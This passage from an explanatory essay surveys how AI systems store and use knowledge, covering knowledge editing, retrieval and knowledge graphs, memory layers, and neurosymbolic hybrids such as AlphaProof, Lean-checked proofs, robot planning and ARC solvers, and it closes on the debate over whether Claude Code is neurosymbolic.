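In 2023, Zexuan Zhong and colleagues tested questions like the spouse example with a benchmark called MQuAKE. The better editing methods made GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, state most of the new facts correctly. But when questions combined a new fact with others and the model had to answer immediately, every method got less than 10% right. Before the edits, the model had answered more than 40% of these questions correctly according to the old facts. Roi Cohen and colleagues found similar failures that year. In their tests,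 putting the new fact in the prompt worked best.

In a 2025 study, Wanli Yang and colleagues found that methods for editing a model's knowledge succeeded only 38.5% of the time under realistic conditions, compared with about 96% in earlier tests. The earlier tests had given the model parts of the right answer while it was answering.

In a knowledge graph, changing the link from Norland to its prime minister also corrects the answer about the prime minister's spouse, because a program finds the spouse by following the new link. Explicit stores can still have a milder form of this problem. Cyc, for example, saves some conclusions in advance for quick lookup and has to recalculate them when an underlying fact changes.

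### Looking facts up in text

Language models use facts in the prompt more flexibly than facts in their weights, so developers often fetch the facts first. A basic retrieval system works as follows:

1. A program splits the documents into passages of perhaps a few hundred words.
2. A network turns each passage into a vector, trained so that passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.
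3. The same network turns the question into a vector q.
4. The program compares q with each passage vector p and picks the passages with the highest similarity, (q · p) / (|q||p|).
5. The language model receives those passages along with the question and writes an answer.

For example, if q is (3, 1), a passage with the vector (6, 2) has a similarity of 1, and a passage with the vector (1, −3) has a similarity of 0. In practice, the vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries.

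Developers can update a retrieval system by replacing a document, and users can check the passages behind an answer. But the system may retrieve the wrong passages, or the model may misinterpret the right ones. In 2024, Stanford researchers tested commercial legal research tools that used retrieval and found that the tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers.

Questions that require combining facts from different documents are harder. One document might report that Carl Holm took office as prime minister of Norland, and another that he married Clara Lind in 2009. The second does not mention Norland, so a search for the spouse of Norland's prime minister may miss it. An agent can instead search for the prime minister, read his name, and then search for his spouse by that name.

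### Retrieval over knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph can connect facts in advance. If it contains the links "Norland – prime minister – Carl Holm" and "Carl Holm – married to – Clara Lind", a program can start at Norland and follow both to reach Clara Lind.

Graphs can also help with questions about a whole collection, such as what the main themes of a thousand news articles are, which no single passage can answer. Microsoft's GraphRAG, which Darren Edge and colleagues described in 2024, uses a language model to extract entities and relations from every passage. It then groups closely linked entities, and the language model summarizes each group. To answer a question, the model draws partial answers from the summaries and combines them. On two collections of about a million words each, a language-model judge rated GraphRAG's answers more comprehensive than those from plain retrieval in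 72% to 83% of comparisons. This is good evidence of coverage but provides little information about accuracy.

Graphs do not always improve answers. In 2025, Bernal Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues compared systems by how well the words of their answers overlapped with the correct ones, scored out of 100. On questions that mostly needed a single fact, Microsoft's GraphRAG scored about 47, plain retrieval about 62, and the researchers' own HippoRAG 2, which combines a graph with the original passages, about 63. On one set of questions that joined facts from different Wikipedia articles, HippoRAG 2 scored about 71 and plain retrieval about 62. On another such set, HippoRAG 2 led plain retrieval by only three points.

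Zhishang Xiang and colleagues, also in 2025, found that plain retrieval matched or beat graphs at looking up simple facts, while graphs helped with complex reasoning and summaries. A graph therefore seems worth building when many questions depend on the same connections. An agent that can search several times may find those connections without a graph.

### Memory inside the network

Some developers instead give the network itself a larger memory. In Meta's memory layers, which Vincent-Pierre Berges and colleagues described in 2024, the network compares a query with a very large set of stored keys, picks the few that match best, and adds up the values attached to them. The network learns both the keys and the values during training. Each key combines two halves, so with 1,000 options for each half, the layer can search a million keys with only 2,000 comparisons. Models with these layers beat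 ordinary models that used more than twice as much computation, and improved most on factual questions.

Because each question uses only a few entries, developers can also update the memory more selectively. In 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta taught a model new facts and then measured how much its score fell on a test of older ones. Ordinary fine-tuning cut the score by 89%, while changing only the memory entries most relevant to the new facts cut it by 11% and taught the model those facts just as well.

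DeepSeek's Engram, from January 2026, uses the last two or three tokens of the text to look up a stored vector, so the network doesn't have to work out from scratch what a familiar phrase, such as a person's name, refers to. DeepSeek compared a 27-billion-weight version with a model that had the same number of weights and used the same amount of computation. Engram scored 3.4 points higher on a broad test of knowledge and 5.0 points higher on a collection of reasoning problems. One explanation is that the lookup leaves more of the network free for other work.

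Neither design is a knowledge base in the critics' sense, because the stored values are lists of numbers that people cannot read as facts. Engram also looks things up by word order, so there is no obvious reason it would cure the reversal curse. The results do support a weaker version of the critics' case, that separating storage from computation improves a network.

### The cost of explicit knowledge

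The usual argument against writing knowledge down by hand is that Cyc cost $200 million. Past attempts to collect knowledge automatically were cheap but uneven. NELL, a program that started reading the web in 2010, had gathered 89 million candidate facts by January 2015, but only about two million of them were high-confidence. It had recorded 9,047 amphibians but no poems.

Language models have made knowledge bases cheaper to build. In 2024, Yujia Hu and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to generate a knowledge graph of 105 million statements about 2.9 million entities, at about a hundredth of the cost of earlier projects. But the statements come from the model's weights, so the graph also contains the model's errors.

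Extracting a graph from trusted documents avoids that problem but loses information. Belinda Mo and colleagues (2025) checked whether graphs built by language models captured 15 facts from each article in a set. Their method, KGGen, captured about 66% and Microsoft's about 48%. If each fact independently has a 66% chance of being captured, a graph contains all three links of a three-step chain only 29% of the time. These losses are a good reason to keep the original passages alongside the graph, as HippoRAG 2 does.

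The objection about cost is therefore much weaker for facts than it used to be, though somebody still has to check the important ones. It is stronger for rules, because automatically built graphs mostly record who did what and where, while Cyc's staff spent their time on rules such as "if you own something, you own all its parts".

### Having a fact and using it

In Cognitive World's *Sometimes the Veneer of Intelligence is Not Enough* (2017), Lenat asked Google how tall the president of the United States was when Donald Trump was born. None of the results he looked at contained the answer. Google could supply Trump's date of birth, the name of the president on that date, and Harry Truman's height, but Lenat had to put these facts together himself. He wrote that Cyc, with 15 million rules and assertions, could answer vastly more questions than Google could with 70 billion facts, because Cyc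 could reason a few steps from what it had.

A language model that can search the web can now make such a plan for itself, which removes much of the contrast. But a model may fail even when it has every fact it needs. The kiwi problem included all the numbers in two or three sentences, and o1-mini subtracted five kiwis because they were small. A larger store of facts would not have corrected that answer, though a rule that small kiwis still count as kiwis might have if the model had applied it.

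## Combining networks with symbolic solvers and programs

The rule that small kiwis still count as kiwis helps a system only if the system applies it every time. Conventional programs are good at this because they apply a rule the same way each time. A neurosymbolic system combines a neural network, which handles language or images, with a conventional program, which carries out the steps that have to be exact.

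Supporters of these systems make two claims that are easy to confuse. The weak claim is that networks perform better with symbolic tools than without them. The strong claim is that a system will reason robustly only if its designers build symbols and operations over variables into its architecture. A hybrid that beats a network on some task supports the weak claim for that task, but it doesn't show whether robust reasoning requires built-in symbols.

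### Three designs

Hybrids differ in what the network passes to the symbolic program and what happens next:

- Translate and solve: a network turns a question into logic or code, and a solver works out the answer.
- Propose and check: a network suggests answers, and an exact program accepts or rejects each one. *Learning program synthesis with self-improving language models* (2025) applies this to the original ARC-AGI test, which shows a few pairs of coloured grids and asks for the rule that turns one grid into the other. A language model writes and revises short programs that might be the rule. The system solved 52% of the public test tasks.
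- Perceive and plan: a network reports which objects are present, and a symbolic program decides what follows or what to do. For example, Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026), in *VLC*, use a vision-language model to recognise the objects in a picture and a logic circuit to apply the rule of the task.

In every case, the exact part can only work with what the network gives it.

### A valid proof of the wrong thing

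Consider a small word problem for a translate-and-solve system: "Only trained staff may use the lathe. Everyone who may use the lathe has a key. Mira is trained. Does Mira have a key?" Let T mean that Mira is trained, U that she may use the lathe and K that she has a key. A correct translation is

U → T

U → K

T

To check whether K follows, the solver adds "not K" and looks for a combination of true and false values that satisfies every line. It finds one in which Mira is trained but may not use the lathe and has no key. Without that line, it also finds combinations in which she has a key, so it reports that the text does not settle whether she has one.

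Now suppose the network misreads "only trained staff" as "all trained staff" and writes T → U for the first line. Then T gives U, and U gives K. When the solver adds "not K", no combination satisfies every line, so it answers "yes" and supplies a two-step proof. Both steps are valid, but the first uses a rule the workshop doesn't have. The solver cannot detect the mistake because it never receives the English. Similarly, if a model translated the kiwi problem into a program that subtracted the five small kiwis, the program would run without errors and print 185.

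A person can easily catch such a mistake in three lines by comparing the formulas with the text, but doing this for thousands of lines is very hard.

### AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in January 2024, combines a language model with a deduction engine, a program that applies rules of geometry until it finds nothing new. To prove that a triangle with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C, a common proof adds a point D halfway between B and C. The triangles ABD and ACD then have sides of the same lengths, so their angles match too. The engine can make these deductions once D is added, but there are infinitely many points one could add, so the language model suggests which to try. It learned to do this from about 100 million computer-generated theorems and proofs.

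AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, while its deduction engine alone solved 14. Shiven Sinha and other researchers later showed that the engine solved 21 when combined with an algebraic method from the 1970s. The network therefore added less than the gap between 14 and 25 suggested.

DeepMind's AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a Lean proof and rejects the proof if any step fails. Such a checker can make an unreliable prover reliable. If each of a network's proofs independently has a 1% chance of being correct, 300 attempts will include a correct one about 95% of the time, and the kernel will reject the incorrect ones.

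AlphaProof learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each proof that Lean's kernel accepted. A language model translated many ordinary problems into Lean for it to practice on. Wrong translations did little harm in training, since a mistranslated problem is still a problem to prove or disprove. People translated the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems by hand, because errors would have mattered there. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, and a newer version of AlphaGeometry solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

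A year later, an unreleased OpenAI model scored 35 points on the 2025 problems within the contestants' time limits. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without a code interpreter or any other symbolic tool, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. Three former medallists graded the proofs for OpenAI. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think also wrote its proofs in ordinary language that summer, and the official graders gave it the same score.

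These results count against the strong claim, at least for olympiad mathematics. But neither company has disclosed exactly how it trained its model, so symbolic checkers may have helped produce abilities that the models later used without the checkers. According to The Decoder, Marcus called OpenAI's result impressive and asked how the model differed from earlier ones, but OpenAI did not say.

### Checked proofs in 2026

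Lean has remained useful even though models can now write proofs without it. PutnamBench contains 672 Lean problems from the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for undergraduates. *Numina Fuse* (2026) lists five systems whose developers reported in August and September 2026 that their system had solved every problem. These results are self-reported, but a Lean proof is unusually easy for outsiders to confirm because anyone can check it with Lean's kernel.

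Models can also translate existing proofs into Lean. The Week's *The controversy over OpenAI's maths miracle* quotes a *New Scientist* report that an AI model formalised Fermat's last theorem in 11 days. The model was presumably Claude, since *From Solvers to Research* (2026) lists a September report from Anthropic on Claude's formalisation of the theorem. According to the theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. To confirm that the Lean code proves this, a reader has to check only the final statement and the definitions it uses, because Lean's kernel checks the proof itself.

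OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, was harder to interpret. In September 2026, the company published a 166-page paper, drafted by a model, which argues that solutions of the equations can break down in finite time. It also published Lean code that it described as a formalisation of the paper's results. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge, found that the code did not match the paper. In one lemma, for example, the paper's estimate is stronger than the code's.

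Suppose that a paper gives an error of at most 1/n² and uses this bound in ten later steps, while the Lean code proves only that the error is at most 1/n and reaches the same theorem by another route. The kernel accepting the code would then be good evidence for the theorem but no evidence for the ten steps. The doubt about OpenAI's result is mainly about the paper. Hansen thinks that the Lean code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

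Mathematicians need the paper to learn anything from the result. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that they generally believed the proof was correct but had learned little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the proof would need serious rewriting before they could learn more.

Many AI-written proofs have no Lean version. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an evaluation in which it gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Later that month, it announced a 1,147-page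 proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists was withholding the proof until its members were convinced it was correct.

### A robot and the Tower of Hanoi

*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) tested a perceive-and-plan system on the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle that reasoning models failed at larger sizes in *The Illusion of Thinking*. A simulated robot arm had to solve the puzzle with numbered blocks on platforms instead of disks on pegs.

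The hybrid's networks located the blocks in camera images and controlled the arm, while a conventional planner chose the moves. Duggan and colleagues compared the hybrid with π₀, a vision-language-action model, which takes images and an instruction and outputs the robot's movements. They fine-tuned one version of this network to play the whole game from a single instruction and another to follow separate commands, such as "pick the red block". They gave the second version the commands for a perfect solution.

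The predicted rates in the table assume that moves are independent and that a robot succeeds at each one as often as it did in a test of single moves. The end-to-end model succeeded at 87% of single moves, so it should solve the three-block puzzle, which takes seven moves, 0.87⁷ ≈ 38% of the time.

| | π₀, end to end | π₀, given a perfect plan | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move | 87.0% | 59.6% | 99.0% |
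| Three blocks (7 moves) | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Predicted for three blocks | 38% | 3% | 93% |
| Four blocks (15 moves) | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| Predicted for four blocks | 12% | Under 1% | 86% |

Steadier movement, rather than symbolic planning, accounts for nearly all of the difference between 95% and 34% success on three blocks. Duggan and colleagues also attribute most of π₀'s failures to movement errors, such as repeatedly missing a block. The version of π₀ that received a perfect plan still performed poorly.

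Four blocks are a better test of generalisation because neither π₀ nor the hybrid had trained on them. If movement errors were the only problem, the end-to-end model should have solved about six of its 50 games, but it solved none. Both versions of π₀ seemed to repeat the three-block solution. The first move goes to the right-hand platform with three blocks and to the middle one with four, but even the version that had received the correct command usually carried the block to the right. The network kept using a route that had worked in training after the task changed, which is a familiar kind of brittleness.

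The planner computed a new solution for four blocks. The symbols also helped the arm move accurately. In *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting*, Lorang, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain that the symbolic description of each skill determines which objects are relevant to it. The network that carries out the skill receives only the positions of those objects relative to the gripper, so it doesn't have to process the rest of the scene.

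Nobody wrote the rules of the puzzle into the hybrid by hand. It inferred them from 50 demonstrations of stacking one block, without ever seeing the puzzle solved, whereas π₀ trained on 300 demonstrations of the puzzle. But people did build in a good deal:

- They labelled the skills in the demonstrations.
- They compared pictures and marked which ones showed the same arrangement of blocks.
- They supplied the planner, as well as a solver that searches for the simplest set of rules consistent with those labels.
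- They trained a separate detector to find the blocks.

The method also assumes that the resulting map of arrangements is complete and free of errors. A person can judge whether two pictures show the same tower, but judging whether two pictures of a cluttered kitchen show the same state would be much harder. Marcus welcomed the results, but acknowledged in his post about them that the system is purpose-built and that he would prefer a general one that works out what each situation requires.

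The hybrid also trained faster, in 34 minutes compared with about 40 hours for each version of π₀, and used about one-eightieth of the energy.

Later work supports both sides. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a vision-language model looks around a simulated home and writes the relevant facts as a planning problem, which a symbolic search then solves. The system completed 94.5–99.5% of tasks in one simulator and 90.3–97.8% in another, and small models with the symbolic search were more reliable than much larger ones without it. *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation* (Chavan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) still describes robot models as brittle in long procedures, and adds explicit graphs of which steps depend on which.

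On the other hand, *Vector-Quantized World Model* (2026) reports that a learned world model completed the four-disk Tower of Hanoi on a real robot. The model learned from recordings of the robot playing with the puzzle and combined the transitions it had observed into a full solution. It uses vector quantisation, which means that it represents what it observes with a limited set of codes. Both supporters and opponents of the strong claim could cite this result, because the codes are somewhat like symbols but were learned in training without human labels.

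### When the network overtook the hybrid

CLEVRER, which Kexin Yi, Joshua Tenenbaum and others released in 2019, contains computer-generated videos of simple objects colliding. A system has to describe what happened, explain it, predict what comes next, and say what would have happened if one object had been missing. The researchers' hybrid, NS-DR, used networks to detect the objects, predict their motion and turn each question into a program, which a hand-written logic engine then ran. NS-DR did much better than the neural networks of the time on every type of question except description, where they were close.

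Ding, Hill and colleagues then built Aloe, a network with no logic engine (*Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning*, 2020). One part learns to divide each video frame into objects without labels. Another, a transformer, compares the objects from all frames with one another and with the words of the question. During training, Aloe also fills in objects that the researchers have hidden, which teaches it how objects move.

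| Share of questions right | Earlier network, MAC (V+) | NS-DR | DCL, a later hybrid | Aloe | Aloe without separate objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 86.4% | 88.1% | 90.7% | 94.0% | 74.9% |
| Explanation | 22.3% | 79.6% | 82.8% | 96.0% | 66.1% |
| Prediction | 42.9% | 68.7% | 82.0% | 87.5% | 58.3% |
| Counterfactual | 25.1% | 42.2% | 46.5% | 75.6% | 32.4% |

Aloe also needed less help from people. It learned only from the right answers, while both hybrids needed examples of questions already translated into programs.

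The system got most counterfactual questions wrong even though its logic was exact, probably because the logic engine depended on a network's prediction of how the remaining objects would move. If that network predicts a collision that would not happen, the engine will reason correctly from a false event and can still give a wrong answer, as in the example of Mira's key.

Ding and colleagues also argue that the symbolic part is itself brittle. CATER, another set of videos, tests whether a system can keep track of objects hidden inside containers. To use NS-DR on CATER, engineers would have to replace its collision rules with rules for hiding and containment. Aloe handled both sets of videos with the same design, although the researchers trained it separately on each.

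The last column of the table suggests that Aloe's win depended partly on built-in structure. When the researchers replaced its separate objects with a grid of image features, its score on counterfactuals fell by 43 points. Lake, Tenenbaum and their colleagues had argued that machines should start with the idea that the world consists of objects. Aloe's designers built in that idea but left out rules about what objects do. Aloe's test videos resembled its training videos, so the scores show that it could learn this task well but are weaker evidence of robustness.

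### AlexNot

Symbolic programs have also made progress without networks. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe AlexNot, a 2026 program that attempts ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the grid puzzles. Each puzzle has its own rule, so nobody can write the answers in beforehand.

AlexNot searches for a short program that reproduces the example grids. Shortness matters because a program can always fit the examples by listing them cell by cell, but such a list gives no answer for a new grid. A program such as "reflect the picture and recolour the largest shape" is much shorter and applies to any grid. AlexNot randomly changes a population of candidate programs and keeps the better ones. Hand-written pattern matchers for basic ideas, such as movement and counting, steer the search towards likely changes.

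It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks, using about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time on each. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a similar score, 12.64%, for the third-place entry in the 2025 contest, but that entry was scored on private tasks, which developers cannot study in advance as they can the public ones. Large commercial models score far higher on ARC-AGI-2 but cost far more per task.

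Case and Danger then joined AlexNot to NVARC, the neural system that had won the 2025 contest, and the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. On its own, NVARC had scored 24.03% on the 2025 private tasks. The two scores may come from different sets of tasks, so the exact gain is uncertain. Combining the two programs could help if they tend to fail on different puzzles. Case and Danger present AlexNot as showing what a symbolic component can contribute, and do not recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

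The symbolic part need not be a programming language. In December 2024, Jeremy Berman set a record on ARC-AGI with a system in which a language model wrote candidate rules as Python programs. *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* describes how he set another record in 2025 after replacing Python with plain English. The model, Grok-4, wrote 30 sets of instructions for each puzzle and revised the best ones if none fitted the examples perfectly. Berman had also changed to a newer model, so the improvement may not be due to English. But the result shows that a propose-and-check system can do well without exact code, as long as it can compare its results with the examples.

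### The argument over Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which lets the Claude model read and edit files and run commands on a user's computer. After its source code leaked, Marcus wrote in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that it was neurosymbolic and a "massive vindication" of what he had argued for 25 years. His main evidence was a 3,167-line file of conventional code with 486 branch points, which he compared to classical symbolic AI. He wrote that Claude Code was better than earlier systems because it was neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

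The obvious objection is that every large program contains thousands of if-then branches. If such code makes a system neurosymbolic, then a phone app that recognises speech and sets an alarm is neurosymbolic too. In 2020 Marcus asked for much more, such as large-scale abstract knowledge and reasoning over it, and ordinary software around a model supplies little of this. One reader who otherwise agreed with him commented that companies had put symbolic code around language models almost from the start, for example by matching strings to filter GPT-3's output. If so, the presence of such code cannot explain why Claude Code is better than its predecessors.

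Marcus partly anticipates this. He describes the hybrid architecture as only the first of the four parts of his 2020 programme and expects the other three to follow. The way Claude Code tests its work is also better evidence for his view than the leaked file. When it writes a function, runs the tests and corrects the function after a failure, it works as a propose-and-check system, and the compiler and interpreter it uses do carry out exact operations over variables.

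His claim about scaling is harder to defend. To test it, researchers could run several generations of models in the same harness, then one model in several harnesses. The leaked code provides neither comparison, but ARC-AGI-3 results provide a rough version of both. The top score rose by about 62 points as models improved, and by another 37 when the best model ran in a different harness. This strongly supports the weak claim, but also shows that better models can matter at least as much as the software around them.

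Whether the strong claim holds depends on what counts as the architecture. Marcus counts a model that calls a code interpreter as neurosymbolic. By that definition, most commercial assistants already have the architecture he wants. Some of them are still unreliable, so symbols are clearly not enough for robustness, though they might be necessary. If the symbols must instead be part of the network's design, the 2025 olympiad results are evidence against the claim, unless training produced something equivalent inside those models, which Marcus has long allowed is possible.
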